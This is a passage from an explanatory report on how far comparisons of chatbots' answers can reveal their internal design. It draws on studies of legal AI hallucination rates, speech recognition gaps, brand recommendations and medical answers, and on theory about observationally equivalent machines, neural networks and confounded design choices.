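All three legal tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for documents relevant to the question and a language model uses them to write an answer. The companies presented this as a remedy for hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false information. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in the Westlaw tool "to nearly zero".

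The researchers registered 202 questions in a public archive before the test. Eighty were general research questions, such as bar exam problems. Another 70 asked about law that varies by place or time, such as the rule in one federal circuit or a recent change in the law. Another 22 were based on a mistaken belief about the law. One of these asked for a case showing that people who walk past solar panels and block the sun can be guilty of stealing energy. The last 30 asked for a simple fact about a case, such as its year or the judge who wrote the opinion.

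The team scored every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, did not address the question or gave no source for a key claim. Another grader rescored 48 answers without seeing the original labels and agreed with 85.4% of them.

| Question category | Questions | GPT-4 | Lexis+ AI | Ask Practical Law AI | Westlaw |
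|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research, hallucinated | 80 | 43% | 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Place or time, hallucinated | 70 | 49% | 19% | 26% | 41% |
| False premise, hallucinated | 22 | 9% | 18% | 5% | 23% |
| Factual recall, hallucinated | 30 | 57% | 3% | 13% | 17% |
| All questions, hallucinated | 202 | 43% | 17% | 17% | 33% |
| All questions, incomplete | 202 | 8% | 18% | 63% | 25% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of the questions, but Lexis+ AI gave complete and accurate answers to 65% and Ask Practical Law AI to only 20%. If incomplete answers are left out, the hallucination rate is 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw, 46% for Ask Practical Law AI and 47% for GPT-4. By that measure, only Lexis+ AI was clearly more reliable than GPT-4. GPT-4 also answered more questions completely and accurately than Westlaw did (49% against 42%), despite having no legal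 database.

The systems' strengths varied by category. GPT-4 had the highest hallucination rate on factual recall and one of the lowest on false premises, although its lead over Lexis+ AI on false premises was small, with two hallucinated answers against four. On the 20 questions that asked for a well-known rule, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright law, GPT-4 hallucinated on one and Westlaw on nine, even though Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4.

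The retrieved documents may have distracted the model. But Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to include a false statement. Westlaw may also have used a different version of GPT-4, and surely gave it different instructions. Magesh and colleagues consider groups of this size too small for meaningful standard errors, so the contrast is best treated as a hypothesis to test on a larger sample.

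### What the legal study shows about retrieval

The results refute the claim that retrieval eliminates hallucination. One system that uses retrieval and still hallucinates regularly is enough to disprove it. The companies had announced that their tools used retrieval, so the test requires no other knowledge of their design.

It is much harder to say how much retrieval helps. The drop from 43% for GPT-4 to 17% for Lexis+ AI may reflect more than retrieval, because the two systems differ in other ways. LexisNexis had published few technical details, but it described at least five "checkpoints" that each prompt passes through. The researchers also instructed GPT-4, but not the legal tools, to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". The legal tools' own hidden instructions may have encouraged them to decline when unsure.

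On the 30 factual recall questions, Westlaw hallucinated on 5 and GPT-4 on 17. But Westlaw gave 23 incomplete answers and only 2 that were complete and correct, against 9 for GPT-4. Retrieval may not explain Westlaw's lower hallucination rate, because an instruction to decline when in doubt could have had the same effect. Lexis+ AI gave 15 complete and correct answers, so retrieval may have helped there. Only the company that makes a product could measure retrieval's effect, by switching it off and leaving everything else the same.

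Each tool listed the documents it had retrieved along with its answer, so the researchers could compare the two and suggest likely causes for individual errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. (One hallucination could have several causes.) Westlaw seems to have often retrieved useful documents but misinterpreted them.

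In one case the researchers could suggest how the search itself had gone wrong. They asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool credited him with *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge decided. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther.

Other errors could not be traced this far. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI described a case about tax court deadlines. The tool listed the documents it had retrieved but not the passages it had passed to the model. Those passages may have lacked the key information, or the model may have failed to use it.

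The cause of Ask Practical Law AI's many incomplete answers is clearer, because Thomson Reuters states that the product searches only a library of practical guides written by the company's own lawyers, which leaves out the text of most cases. From the answers alone, a cautious model with a full library would be an equally good explanation.

### The companies' replies

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study covered only its other product, Ask Practical Law AI. The company objected that this was the wrong tool for the study's questions, but the researchers pointed out that it marketed the Practical Law library for general legal research. The company granted access after the first version appeared, and the team tested AI-Assisted Research in late May 2024, about a month after finishing with the other systems. Its hallucination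 rate and its share of complete and accurate answers were both almost twice as high as those of Ask Practical Law AI.

Thomson Reuters also said that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in its own tests, and that the study included kinds of questions its customers rarely asked. Only the company knows what its customers usually ask. The mix of questions affects an overall score, but reweighting the four categories could not bring Westlaw's accuracy in the study to about 90%, because it hallucinated on at least a sixth of the questions in every category. The rest of the disagreement must come from the particular questions within each category, the scoring or changes to the product.

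Part of the dispute with LexisNexis was about what counts as a hallucination. The company had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and later explained that "our promise is not perfection". It considered a citation free of hallucination if the link led to a real legal document. The study also counted an answer as a hallucination if it cited a real document that did not support the claim, and a lawyer who relies on the answer needs this stricter standard.

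LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool after the test, so the published rates do not apply to it. The tools, especially Lexis+ AI, were already changing during the study, and the researchers could not tell whether a new underlying model or the company's own engineering was responsible. The GPT-4 version they used dates from April 2024, so the figures describe the products as they were that spring and are not a guide to current ones.

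### Identical words in different voices

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), an earlier study, came closer to identifying a cause, also without inside access to the systems. Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran almost 20 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers through services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. The rate averaged 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and it was higher for Black speakers on all five services.

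The two main parts of a speech recognizer at that time were usually an acoustic model, which matched sounds to possible words, and a language model, which estimated which sequences of words were likely. The gap could have come from an acoustic model that handled some accents badly, or from a language model that poorly predicted the grammar and vocabulary of African American speech.

Koenecke and colleagues tested whether language models or acoustic models caused the gap in speech recognition errors between Black and white speakers. They compared recordings of short phrases that speakers from both groups had said in exactly the same words. A language model should assign a phrase the same probability whoever says it, so if the language models had caused the gap, it should have shrunk on these phrases. The error rate for Black speakers was still about twice as high, so the researchers concluded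 that the acoustic models, which process the sound, were responsible.

The phrases work like minimal pairs because the words stay the same while the voice changes. The conclusion also depends on knowing, from outside the test, that the systems had two separate parts. If a single network had converted sound directly into text, the same result would still have shown trouble with the sound of the speech, but it couldn't have been traced to a separate acoustic component.

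The two-part test narrowed the cause to the acoustic models but did not explain why they did worse. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too little audio from Black speakers, but the design of the acoustic network could also have contributed. Recording conditions could have contributed too, since the Black and white speakers came from different interview projects in different places, and the microphones and rooms may have differed even when the words were identical.

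A chatbot tester rarely has a contrast like this, because rewording a question changes what the router, the filters, the search tool and the model all receive.

### When the format separates the systems

*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers an architectural explanation for a difference between question formats. In the study, ten language models wrote English test questions for American schools. Some questions were multiple choice, with one or several correct options. Others had a blank to fill in, and for these the model also had to list every acceptable answer. A commercial AI evaluator then passed or failed each question.

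In the most controlled comparison, five models wrote grade 12 fill-in questions under the same rules, and their pass rates ranged from 82.8% to 96.7%, a spread of 13.9 points. The spread was 3.9 points for the multiple-choice formats, where nearly every question passed. Someone who looked only at multiple choice might conclude that the models were equally good at writing tests.

Part of this contrast comes from the percentage scale. The fill-in spread is 1.81 in log-odds. If the multiple-choice rates had run from 95.1% to 99.0%, for example, their 3.9-point spread would be 1.63 in log-odds, almost as large. The differences are easier to see in the fill-in format, but the models may differ almost as much in their odds of writing a good multiple-choice question.

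The finding that fill-in questions are harder to write is better supported. Every model tested on both formats did worse at writing fill-ins than ordinary multiple choice, by 2.8 to 16.8 points. Three AI judges from other companies rescored 390 questions without seeing the first verdicts, and they also found more faults in the fill-ins. Their verdicts on individual questions matched the original evaluator's only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The order of the formats is therefore more reliable than any exact pass rate, though neither was tested with students.

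Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the way language models produce text, one token after another. When a model writes a multiple-choice question, it creates all the options itself. For a fill-in question, it has to find the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers in English. They argue that a system that lists answers one by one is structurally bad at this. As evidence, they report that rules against listing too many answers led models to leave out correct ones, and rules against omissions had the opposite effect.

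That trade-off fits the study's explanation, but it would also appear if the task were just hard. A human teacher told to be stricter about synonyms would probably miss some good ones too. The study has no comparison with a system that produces text in another way, so it cannot show what the architecture contributes. And if all the models share this weakness, the weakness cannot explain why one passes 96.7% of the time and another 82.8%. The study presents the shifting errors as suggesting a trade-off, not demonstrating one.

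### Brand recommendations in two subject areas

Companies increasingly pay to find out how often chatbots recommend their products. Dmitrij Żatuchin, who founded a business that sells such measurements, has published several studies of chatbots' answers. For *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026), he asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro 250 questions each about business software, consulting, financial technology, online shopping and health technology. He repeated every question five times in February 2026 and five times in September, and counted how often the answers mentioned 50 chosen brands.

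The scoring method greatly affected the results. The first version of the analysis searched for the letters "ey" to find the consulting firm EY, so it also matched words such as "they", "key" and "journey". Correcting this reduced the count of answers mentioning EY from 2,912 to 437 and moved EY from first to sixth among the consulting firms. This and other corrections raised the share of questions on which all three systems had the same most-mentioned brand from 41.6% to 57.2%.

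GPT-5.2, Gemini and Perplexity all gave the same top brand for 42% of questions that described a problem and asked what to use, and for 60 to 64% of questions of every other type. GPT-5.2 and Gemini, which ran without web search, agreed with each other on 74% of questions. Each agreed with Perplexity, which searches the web for every answer, on about 64%. The same pattern appeared in September.

The comparison cannot show that search caused the difference, because Perplexity, the only system with search, also came from another company and used another model. Even if search made no difference and each pair among the three systems was equally likely to agree most, there would be a one-in-three chance that the two without search agreed most. Asking more questions, or asking them again in September, makes the agreement rates more precise but does not add any systems. Żatuchin writes that the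 statistics "identify no causal mechanism".

*System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Żatuchin, 2026) combines the February answers with answers to other questions, including requests for gift ideas. For gifts, Gemini named an average of 8.41 different brands per answer and GPT-5.2 named 0.94. For the business and shopping questions, GPT-5.2 named more, with an average of 3.91 to Gemini's 3.01. A classifier trained on summaries of brand behavior from the business and shopping answers misidentified the system for all 22 summaries of gift answers.

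The gift result is fairly solid. The software that counted brands missed many in GPT-5.2's answers, mostly games, toys and platforms, but a fuller count of a sample found only 2.0 per answer, still far below Gemini's average. The business and shopping result is weaker, because a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 83.1% of Gemini's answers in mid-sentence, and an answer that stops early names fewer brands. Among the answers that did finish, Żatuchin found the same order, with 3.1 brands for Gemini and 3.91 for GPT-5.2, but the answers that finish under a length limit tend to be the short ones. Without the limit, Gemini might have named more brands than GPT-5.2 in both subject areas.

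The two studies share the February data, so the cutoff also affects the first one. In that study, Gemini's odds of naming a given brand were 36% lower than GPT-5.2's, and the length limit could explain some of that gap.

Żatuchin proposes a test that would separate these possibilities. Every system would answer questions in at least five subject areas, with the same instructions and enough room to finish its answers. The test would run twice, at least three months apart, and include an open-weight model that stays the same. A second piece of collection software would put the same questions to the same systems. The results would show how much of a pattern comes from the system and how much from the subject or the collection method, but not which part of a closed system is responsible.

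### Medical answers and missing links

Medical comparisons tend to be smaller. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (Ying, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covered 11 popular searches about injuries to a cartilage structure in the wrist, such as "tfcc tear" and "tfcc surgery". The researchers entered each search once into ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on August 3, 2026. Two orthopedic physicians scored the 44 answers with the platform names removed.

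Four of Copilot's 11 answers and four of Gemini's contained inaccurate or misleading medical statements, while none of ChatGPT's or Perplexity's did. No answer met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice, and all 44 were harder to read than the researchers' sixth-grade target. With only 11 searches, four inaccurate answers against none is weak evidence of a difference between two chatbots (p = 0.125 in an exact test for paired results). The researchers ran each search only once, so the results don't show whether the same errors would appear again.

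The services differed most clearly in how often they showed sources. Perplexity showed links in all 11 answers, Copilot in 5, ChatGPT in 1 and Gemini in none. Ying and colleagues report that all four had search or retrieval switched on by default, so the lack of links doesn't show that Gemini had not searched the web. They state that they did not infer any architecture, parameters, training data or update details that the services had not disclosed, and they could not establish which models were behind Copilot and Perplexity. The difference in links matters even without those details, because a patient who wants to check a claim needs the link, whatever the reason it is missing.

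Displayed links are a poor record of a search. Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, points out that a system can retrieve pages it never cites, write from what the model learned in training, or attach citations after choosing an answer. Counts of the links can also be wrong. In the study's main dataset, automatic labeling identified only one of Gemini's 23,032 citations as a company website, because Gemini's links pass through a Google address that hides the real site. After a correction, the number rose to 1,477. Anyone who trusted the first count would have looked for a design decision to explain a near-absence of company websites that was really a labeling error.

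### Which patterns carry over to new subjects

The most consistent finding is that different systems have trouble with the same questions. In the business school test by Patel and colleagues, the disciplines ranked in the same order of difficulty for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A question's discipline mattered far more than whether it involved numbers, called for a subjective judgment or concerned a real company. Fill-in questions were also harder for every model tested on both formats. Such shared patterns help predict where the next system will do poorly, but they give no evidence of how the systems' designs differ.

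A tendency to leave questions unanswered is less consistent across question types. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 63% of the legal questions overall, but to only 1 of the 20 about well-known rules and all 20 about how one Supreme Court case had treated another. How often it answers in a new area of law probably depends on what its library contains.

Stability over time also doesn't guarantee that a result will hold for other subjects. The brand study asked the same questions in February and September. The shares of answers naming each brand were almost perfectly correlated between the two months (0.994), and the leading brand stayed the same in all five industries. Repeating the same questions cannot test whether results depend on the subject, as the apparent reversal between gift ideas and business questions suggests they do.

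Perplexity's advantage in showing sources does seem to hold across topics. Ying and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it for sexually transmitted diseases and kidney dialysis, as would be expected of a product feature that applies to every answer. However, the advantage may depend on how testers access the product. In 99.7% of the answers that Żatuchin collected from Perplexity through the API, the text had no web address or bracketed citation, because the API delivers sources in a separate data field. A tester who saved only the text would have concluded that Perplexity almost never cites sources.

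## Why the same answers fit many designs

Perplexity's missing citations came from a mistake in collecting the answers, and a careful tester can avoid such mistakes. Even with perfect data, though, it is hard to infer a system's design from its answers, for three reasons. Different designs can give the same answers, and training the same design twice can produce systems that answer differently. Commercial products also differ in many design choices at once, so a difference between two products' answers has many possible causes.

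### Machines that no experiment can tell apart

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine by entering inputs and reading outputs, without looking inside. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input symbol moves the machine from one state to another, and each state produces an output symbol.

Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out one machine from all possible machines. Suppose an experimenter enters 1,000 symbols. Someone could build another machine that copies the original, counts its inputs, and starts to behave differently at the 1,001st. The experiment would give the same result on both machines.

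Some machines with different designs give the same outputs however long the experiment lasts. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996) give an example in *Deterministic Automata*. One machine has two states, each of which outputs 0 and returns to itself after every input. Another has a single state that does the same. Both output only zeros, so no experiment can reveal how many states either one has. Such designs are observationally equivalent, meaning they give the same outputs on every test available to the observer.

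An engineer can produce the smallest machine with a given behavior by taking any machine that has it and merging all the states that would give the same outputs from then on. Calude and colleagues prove that this smallest machine is unique, apart from the names of its states. Complete knowledge of a machine's behavior would therefore identify the simplest design that could produce it, but would not show that the manufacturer had chosen that design.

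### The same problem in neural networks

A neural network passes numbers through layers of hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. One common type, the ReLU, computes max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

One simple network has a single input, *x*, and two hidden units that compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). Its output is the first minus the second. If *x* is 3, the output is 3 − 0 = 3. If *x* is −2, it is 0 − 2 = −2. The output always equals *x*, so a network with no hidden units that passes *x* along would give the same answer to every input. A tester who saw only the answers could not tell whether the network had a hidden layer.

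Networks with the same architecture can also have different weights and identical outputs. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes two ways to change the weights without changing the outputs. One reorders the units in a hidden layer and moves their connections with them. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders. The other multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. For example, 2 × max(0, 3*x*) equals 1 × max(0, 6*x*).

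Reordering and rescaling hidden units do little to support skepticism about inferring design, since no company would call the order of its hidden units a design choice. In many networks, these two operations are also the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings in which the network's function determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling. They also proved that most architectures can compute functions that no shallower network of any width can match, except perhaps one with very special weights, so in such cases behavior does reveal something about depth.

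Outputs can therefore sometimes reveal a network's interior, but these theorems assume that the observer knows the exact output for every possible input and that the network is a plain ReLU network. A chatbot tester has perhaps a few thousand answers, each generated by randomly sampling words, from a more complicated network surrounded by filters and hidden instructions. Grillo and Montúfar also found regions in which the weights can vary in further ways without changing the function, even though the network has no redundant units.

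### Models trained to imitate other models

Exact equivalence is probably rare among commercial models, but developers create approximate equivalence on purpose. In distillation, they train a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. On subjects where a small student matches its teacher, its answers do not show that it is smaller.

A student can also have a different architecture. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) converted models from the open-weight Qwen2.5 family. These models are transformers, the standard design for language models. The researchers replaced their softmax attention, which uses all the earlier tokens to produce each new one, with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. They kept most of the rest of the design, trained the new layers to reproduce the outputs of the old ones, and then trained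 the whole network to match the original's token probabilities. The conversion used less than 0.005% as much text as the original training, and cost under $2,000 for a model with 72 billion parameters.

To compare each converted model with its original, the researchers subtracted the score expected from guessing and then divided one remainder by the other. Their best conversion of a 7-billion-parameter model kept 92% of the original's score on MMLU and 98% on Lambada, which tests prediction of a passage's last word. On five other benchmarks, it averaged 101%. If an original model scored 75% on a four-choice test, keeping 92% would mean a score of about 71%. A tester with 100 questions could easily miss that difference, or put it down to chance. (Similar scores do not mean that the two models answer each question alike, so this is a looser equivalence than Moore's.)

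The converted models did show limitations on complex tasks with long texts. Finding such a weakness in a closed system would not show that the system uses linear attention, because training can cause the same weakness. Before the last stage of the conversion, the models already had linear attention and made poor use of context. The last stage used longer texts to try to improve this without changing the architecture.

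### Equal fit does not mean equal probability

A giant table of prepared answers could imitate any chatbot for a limited set of questions, but nobody should take this as a serious theory of how ChatGPT works. Designs that fit the answers equally well can still differ greatly in probability. Bayes's rule shows how the answers and the tester's other knowledge combine:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(answers | design 1) / P(answers | design 2)

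Suppose a tester knows from published research that most similar products use softmax attention, and puts the odds at 9 to 1 that this product uses it rather than linear attention. If both designs predict the observed answers equally well, the odds are still 9 to 1 after the test. The tester can reasonably be 90% confident that the product uses softmax attention, but all of that confidence comes from the published research, so reporting it as a finding of the test would be misleading.

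An answer is evidence about a system's design when some designs are more likely to produce it than others. Suppose a chatbot gives the exact score of an obscure soccer match played last night. If a system with live search would get this right 90% of the time and a system without it would guess right 5% of the time, one correct answer multiplies the odds that the chatbot has live search by 18.

### One design, many behaviors

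Two systems with the same design can also give different answers. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test. The random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, may affect which of these models a developer gets.

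Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Let *β* be the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* the average number of days that person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, and data from that period determine only this difference. A disease with *β* = 1.3 and *D* = 1 and one with *β* = 0.4 and *D* = 10 both grow at 0.3 per day, so their early case counts look the same. But in the standard model, the one-day disease peaks with about 3% of the population infected at once, and the ten-day disease with about 40%.

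D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in image recognition. They trained a ResNet-50 network 50 times on the same pictures, changing only the random seed. The models averaged 75.9% correct on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores on the pixelated pictures follow a bell curve, the best and worst models would be about 11 points apart. A tester who saw only those two models might suspect that one had been trained on blurry photographs.

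The researchers also trained the language model BERT five times from scratch, then ran the final stage of training 20 separate times on each version. The resulting 100 models were about equally good at judging whether two sentences had similar meanings, with scores that correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The team then checked whether each model considered "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these judgments and the actual share of women in each profession was about 0.3 in some models and reached 0.7 in others. All 100 models had learned from the same text, so an outsider who attributed the stronger stereotyping to different training text would be wrong.

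These models are small and old by current standards, and companies do not normally train a flagship model 50 times to see how much the results vary. The size of the effect in today's chatbots is therefore unknown. D'Amour and colleagues also found the effect in a much larger image model, which was first trained on about 300 million pictures.

### Why more varied questions help

The pixelated pictures revealed differences that the standard test had not, and new question types can do the same for chatbots. Whenever two candidate designs would produce different answers to a question, the answer can be evidence against one of them. D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by scoring subgroups separately, altering the test material, and comparing matched inputs, much like minimal pairs. In one case, they trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease. The versions' results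 varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test.

But a result on one question type may reveal little about the next. Among the image models, scores on one kind of damaged picture were only weakly related to scores on the standard test or on other kinds of damage. Moore's argument still applies after any finite list of questions. Some possible designs give the same answers to the whole list but differ on other questions, and some give the same answers to every possible question.

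Epidemiologists address a similar problem with other kinds of evidence. Studies of patients help establish how long people stay infectious, and surveys of social contacts help establish the transmission rate. A tester of AI systems could similarly use the company's documentation or a setting that changes one part of the product.

### Ten differences and three contrasts

Even if a given design always produced the same behavior, comparisons between companies' systems would be confounded. The systems differ in several design choices at once, so the tester cannot attribute a difference in output to any one of them.

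Suppose four chatbots differ in ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether they use search and whether their training data include the past six months. In the simplest possible model, each choice adds a fixed number of points to the score:

score = baseline + effect 1 × choice 1 + … + effect 10 × choice 10

Each choice is 1 if the product has the feature and 0 if it does not. Four scores give four equations but eleven unknowns (the baseline and the ten effects). The baseline uses up one equation, which leaves at most three independent contrasts between the products. In a typical case, an analyst could pick any values for seven effects and still find values for the other three that reproduce every score exactly.

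Estimating the effects of ten design choices takes at least eleven products that combine the choices in different ways. If every product with search also has newer training data, adding more such products cannot separate their effects. Asking more questions does not add a product, and adding question types does not help either, because each choice can have a different effect on each type. Search, for example, may matter a great deal for recent events and not at all for arithmetic. Estimating the effects this way also requires the tester to know all ten choices for each product, which is seldom possible with closed systems.

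*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested how 25 open and closed models understood statements such as "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", which people usually take to mean that there is pizza either way. Dense models, which use the whole network for every token, averaged 63.6%. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of it for each token, averaged 66.4%. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.70).

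This result does not rule out an effect of architecture. The 17 dense models included DistilBERT, a small model from an earlier generation that got none of the critical questions right, so the two groups differed in age and size as well as architecture. Morosi and colleagues also classed GPT-5 and three Claude models as dense, although OpenAI and Anthropic have not published those architectures. They acknowledge that the uneven number of models in each category limits causal conclusions.

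### Four explanations for a gap on recent events

In the invented example of chatbots A and B, B answered 80 of 100 questions about recent events correctly and A answered 60. There are at least four plausible explanations:

- B searches the web while it answers.
- B learned from more recent training data.
- B's system prompt contains today's date. Without it, A may know about this year's election but assume that "the latest election" means the previous one.
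- B is more willing to answer. A might decline 30 questions and get 60 of the other 70 right, while B attempts all 100.

Each explanation predicts different results if the tester changes the questions or settings. The table assumes that only one of the four explanations applies.

| Test | Live search | Later training data | Date in the prompt | Readiness to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn search off | Gap closes | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |
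| Ask about yesterday's events | B does well | Both do badly | Both do badly | B guesses, mostly wrongly |
| State today's date in each question | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap closes | Gap remains |
| Require a best guess | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap narrows or closes |
| Group questions by month | B leads up to yesterday | B's lead ends at its own data cutoff | B leads when the wording depends on today's date | B leads where A declines |

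These tests change one thing within a product, so they are more informative than adding a third company's chatbot. The speech study's use of identical phrases was similar, and it narrowed the possible causes of a gap without inside access.

Questions with false premises can also help. B detected only 50 of the 100 false premises, compared with 70 for A. This result is consistent with B answering too readily, because a system that attempts everything will also attempt questions that make no sense. It would also be consistent with B having live search but being bad at detecting false premises, so the tester should count refusals and wrong answers separately.

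A gap may have several causes, and a test may close only part of it. If requiring a best guess reduced the gap from 20 points to 10 on 100 questions, the change could easily be chance, so it would be weak evidence that readiness explains half the gap. The standard error of the original gap was 6.3 points. If the new gap had the same standard error and the results were independent, the standard error of the change would be 8.9 points. With 400 questions, the standard error of the change would fall to about 4.5 points.

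Some pairs of explanations would remain tied even after all five tests:

- **Search and its instructions.** The switch that turns search off may also change the system prompt.
- **Training data and inserted facts.** A company can add a summary of recent news to the system prompt. Like newer training data, it would still work with search off and would stop at a certain date. Questions about minor events might help, because a prompt has room for only so many facts, but a larger network that remembers more from the same data would also do well on those.
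- **A date in the prompt and a habit from training.** Post-training could teach a model to assume that time has passed since its data ended. Stating the date would help A catch up in either case.
- **Readiness from instructions and readiness from training.** A request for a best guess could override both.

A tester could reasonably conclude that B's advantage disappears when search is off, which may be all customers need to know, but still not be able to tell which hidden component is responsible.

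### What open models can show

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by studying models whose designs are public. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected the documented designs of 92 open models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. With so many models, they could use regression to estimate how individual design choices relate to test scores.

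Researchers first predicted each language model's benchmark scores from its number of parameters and the amount of text it was trained on. Adding other features, such as the share of computer code in the training data and the type of attention, reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by between about 3% on a mathematics test and 28% on Lambada. The average error fell from 9.5 points to 6.9 on Lambada, and from 8.1 to 6.9 on HumanEval, a programming test.

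The clearest pattern was that models trained on more code did better at programming, but tended to do worse on language tests when code exceeded roughly 20 to 25% of their training data. A share of 15 to 25% seemed to balance the two. Architectural choices unrelated to size had small effects. After a correction for publication bias, the largest averaged 3.4 points, for a form of attention that saves memory by sharing some of its calculations.

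Regression can still attribute a difference to the wrong cause, since companies that use more code may also differ in ways that nobody recorded. Liu and colleagues therefore trained their own 460-million-parameter models on different mixes of data. The results largely confirmed the pattern for code and the finding that more web text goes with less truthful answers, although one of the two measures of truthfulness was slightly better with 50% web text than with 30%. Controlled runs like these are the best evidence that a design choice causes a difference, if the difference is larger than the variation between random seeds.

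These results relate known designs to scores, and inferring a design from scores is much harder. The regression's predictions were off by an average of 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the accuracy test. An architectural choice that changes a score by at most 3.4 points would therefore be hard to detect in a closed model, even if the tester knew the model's size and how much text it was trained on.

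One finding does link outputs to training data, an exception to the rule that outputs reveal little about design. The researchers had the models write freely from a prompt containing only a start-of-text marker, and collected 5,000 to 10,000 samples from each. An AI classifier sorted the samples into categories such as web text, books and code. The share of web-like text in a model's output correlated strongly with the share in its documented training data (*r* = 0.92). However, this finding applies to base models, which have no post-training or system prompt to change how they write.

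Applying the regression to a closed system assumes that each design choice has the same effect there as in the open models. This is doubtful for commercial chatbots. The 92 open models exclude mixture-of-experts designs and anything with post-training, and few have more than 50 billion parameters. The method is also meant for models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, while Goldstein and colleagues note that leading models have often required more than 10 trillion. Applying the results of the controlled runs assumes that an effect seen at 460 million parameters persists after a large increase in scale and all the later training. Only the company that built a system could check this.

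### Predicting results from a known design

Anyone who explains a pattern by a design choice is also claiming to know what that choice would produce. *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models and people can make such predictions. Each of its 500 questions describes an artificial dataset and three ways to train a small network on it, including the code. The test-taker must pick the one that will give the best result. The researchers ran every option with ten random seeds and kept a question only if the winner's worst run beat every run of the other two.

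In 170 of the questions, the three options differed only in architecture. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in 61% of these and GPT-5.6 Sol in 58%, compared with 33% for guessing. GPT-6 Astra scored 38%, which is within the range expected from chance. When the options differed only in the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, all three models scored between 84 and 87%. One of the two best human researchers answered only 22 of the architecture questions and got 64% of them right, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 43 to 80%.

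The models also made too little use of the data. Ren and colleagues built pairs of questions in which the same three options had different winners on two datasets. Someone who ignored the dataset could get at most half of these questions right. The four AI models tested got 46 to 50% right and usually picked the same option for both datasets.

The networks in this benchmark are tiny and train for at most 2,048 steps, so people who work on large language models may be much better at predicting those models' results. The benchmark also measures only how well someone can predict results from a known design, not how well they can infer a design from results. But inferring a design with Bayes's rule requires estimating how probable the answers would be under each candidate design. For architecture, the leading AI models often get that estimate wrong even when they have the full training code.

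## Explanations that needed the maker's own records

People outside AI companies often try to explain a chatbot's behavior by its design, and sometimes the company's records or a later experiment show how good the explanation was. Four well-known cases from 2022 to 2026 attracted attention because the obvious explanation was wrong, incomplete or unsupported, and because somebody later published better evidence. Correct guesses that the company never comments on don't attract attention in this way, so these cases show some of the ways outside explanations fail, but not how often they do.

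### The model that kept picking 97

In 2022, OpenAI's API offered text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Users noticed that its answers varied oddly little. When they asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97. When they gave it the start of a story in which a man tells a chatbot that machines have no rights, its continuations repeatedly had the man end the conversation by leaving.

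Researchers called this mode collapse and measured it by entropy, which is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability of each possible answer. A model that gave all 101 integers the same probability would have an entropy of 6.7 bits. If it gave one number half the probability and spread the rest evenly over the others, the entropy would be 4.3 bits. (They had grey-box access, because the API returned the probabilities of the likeliest tokens.)

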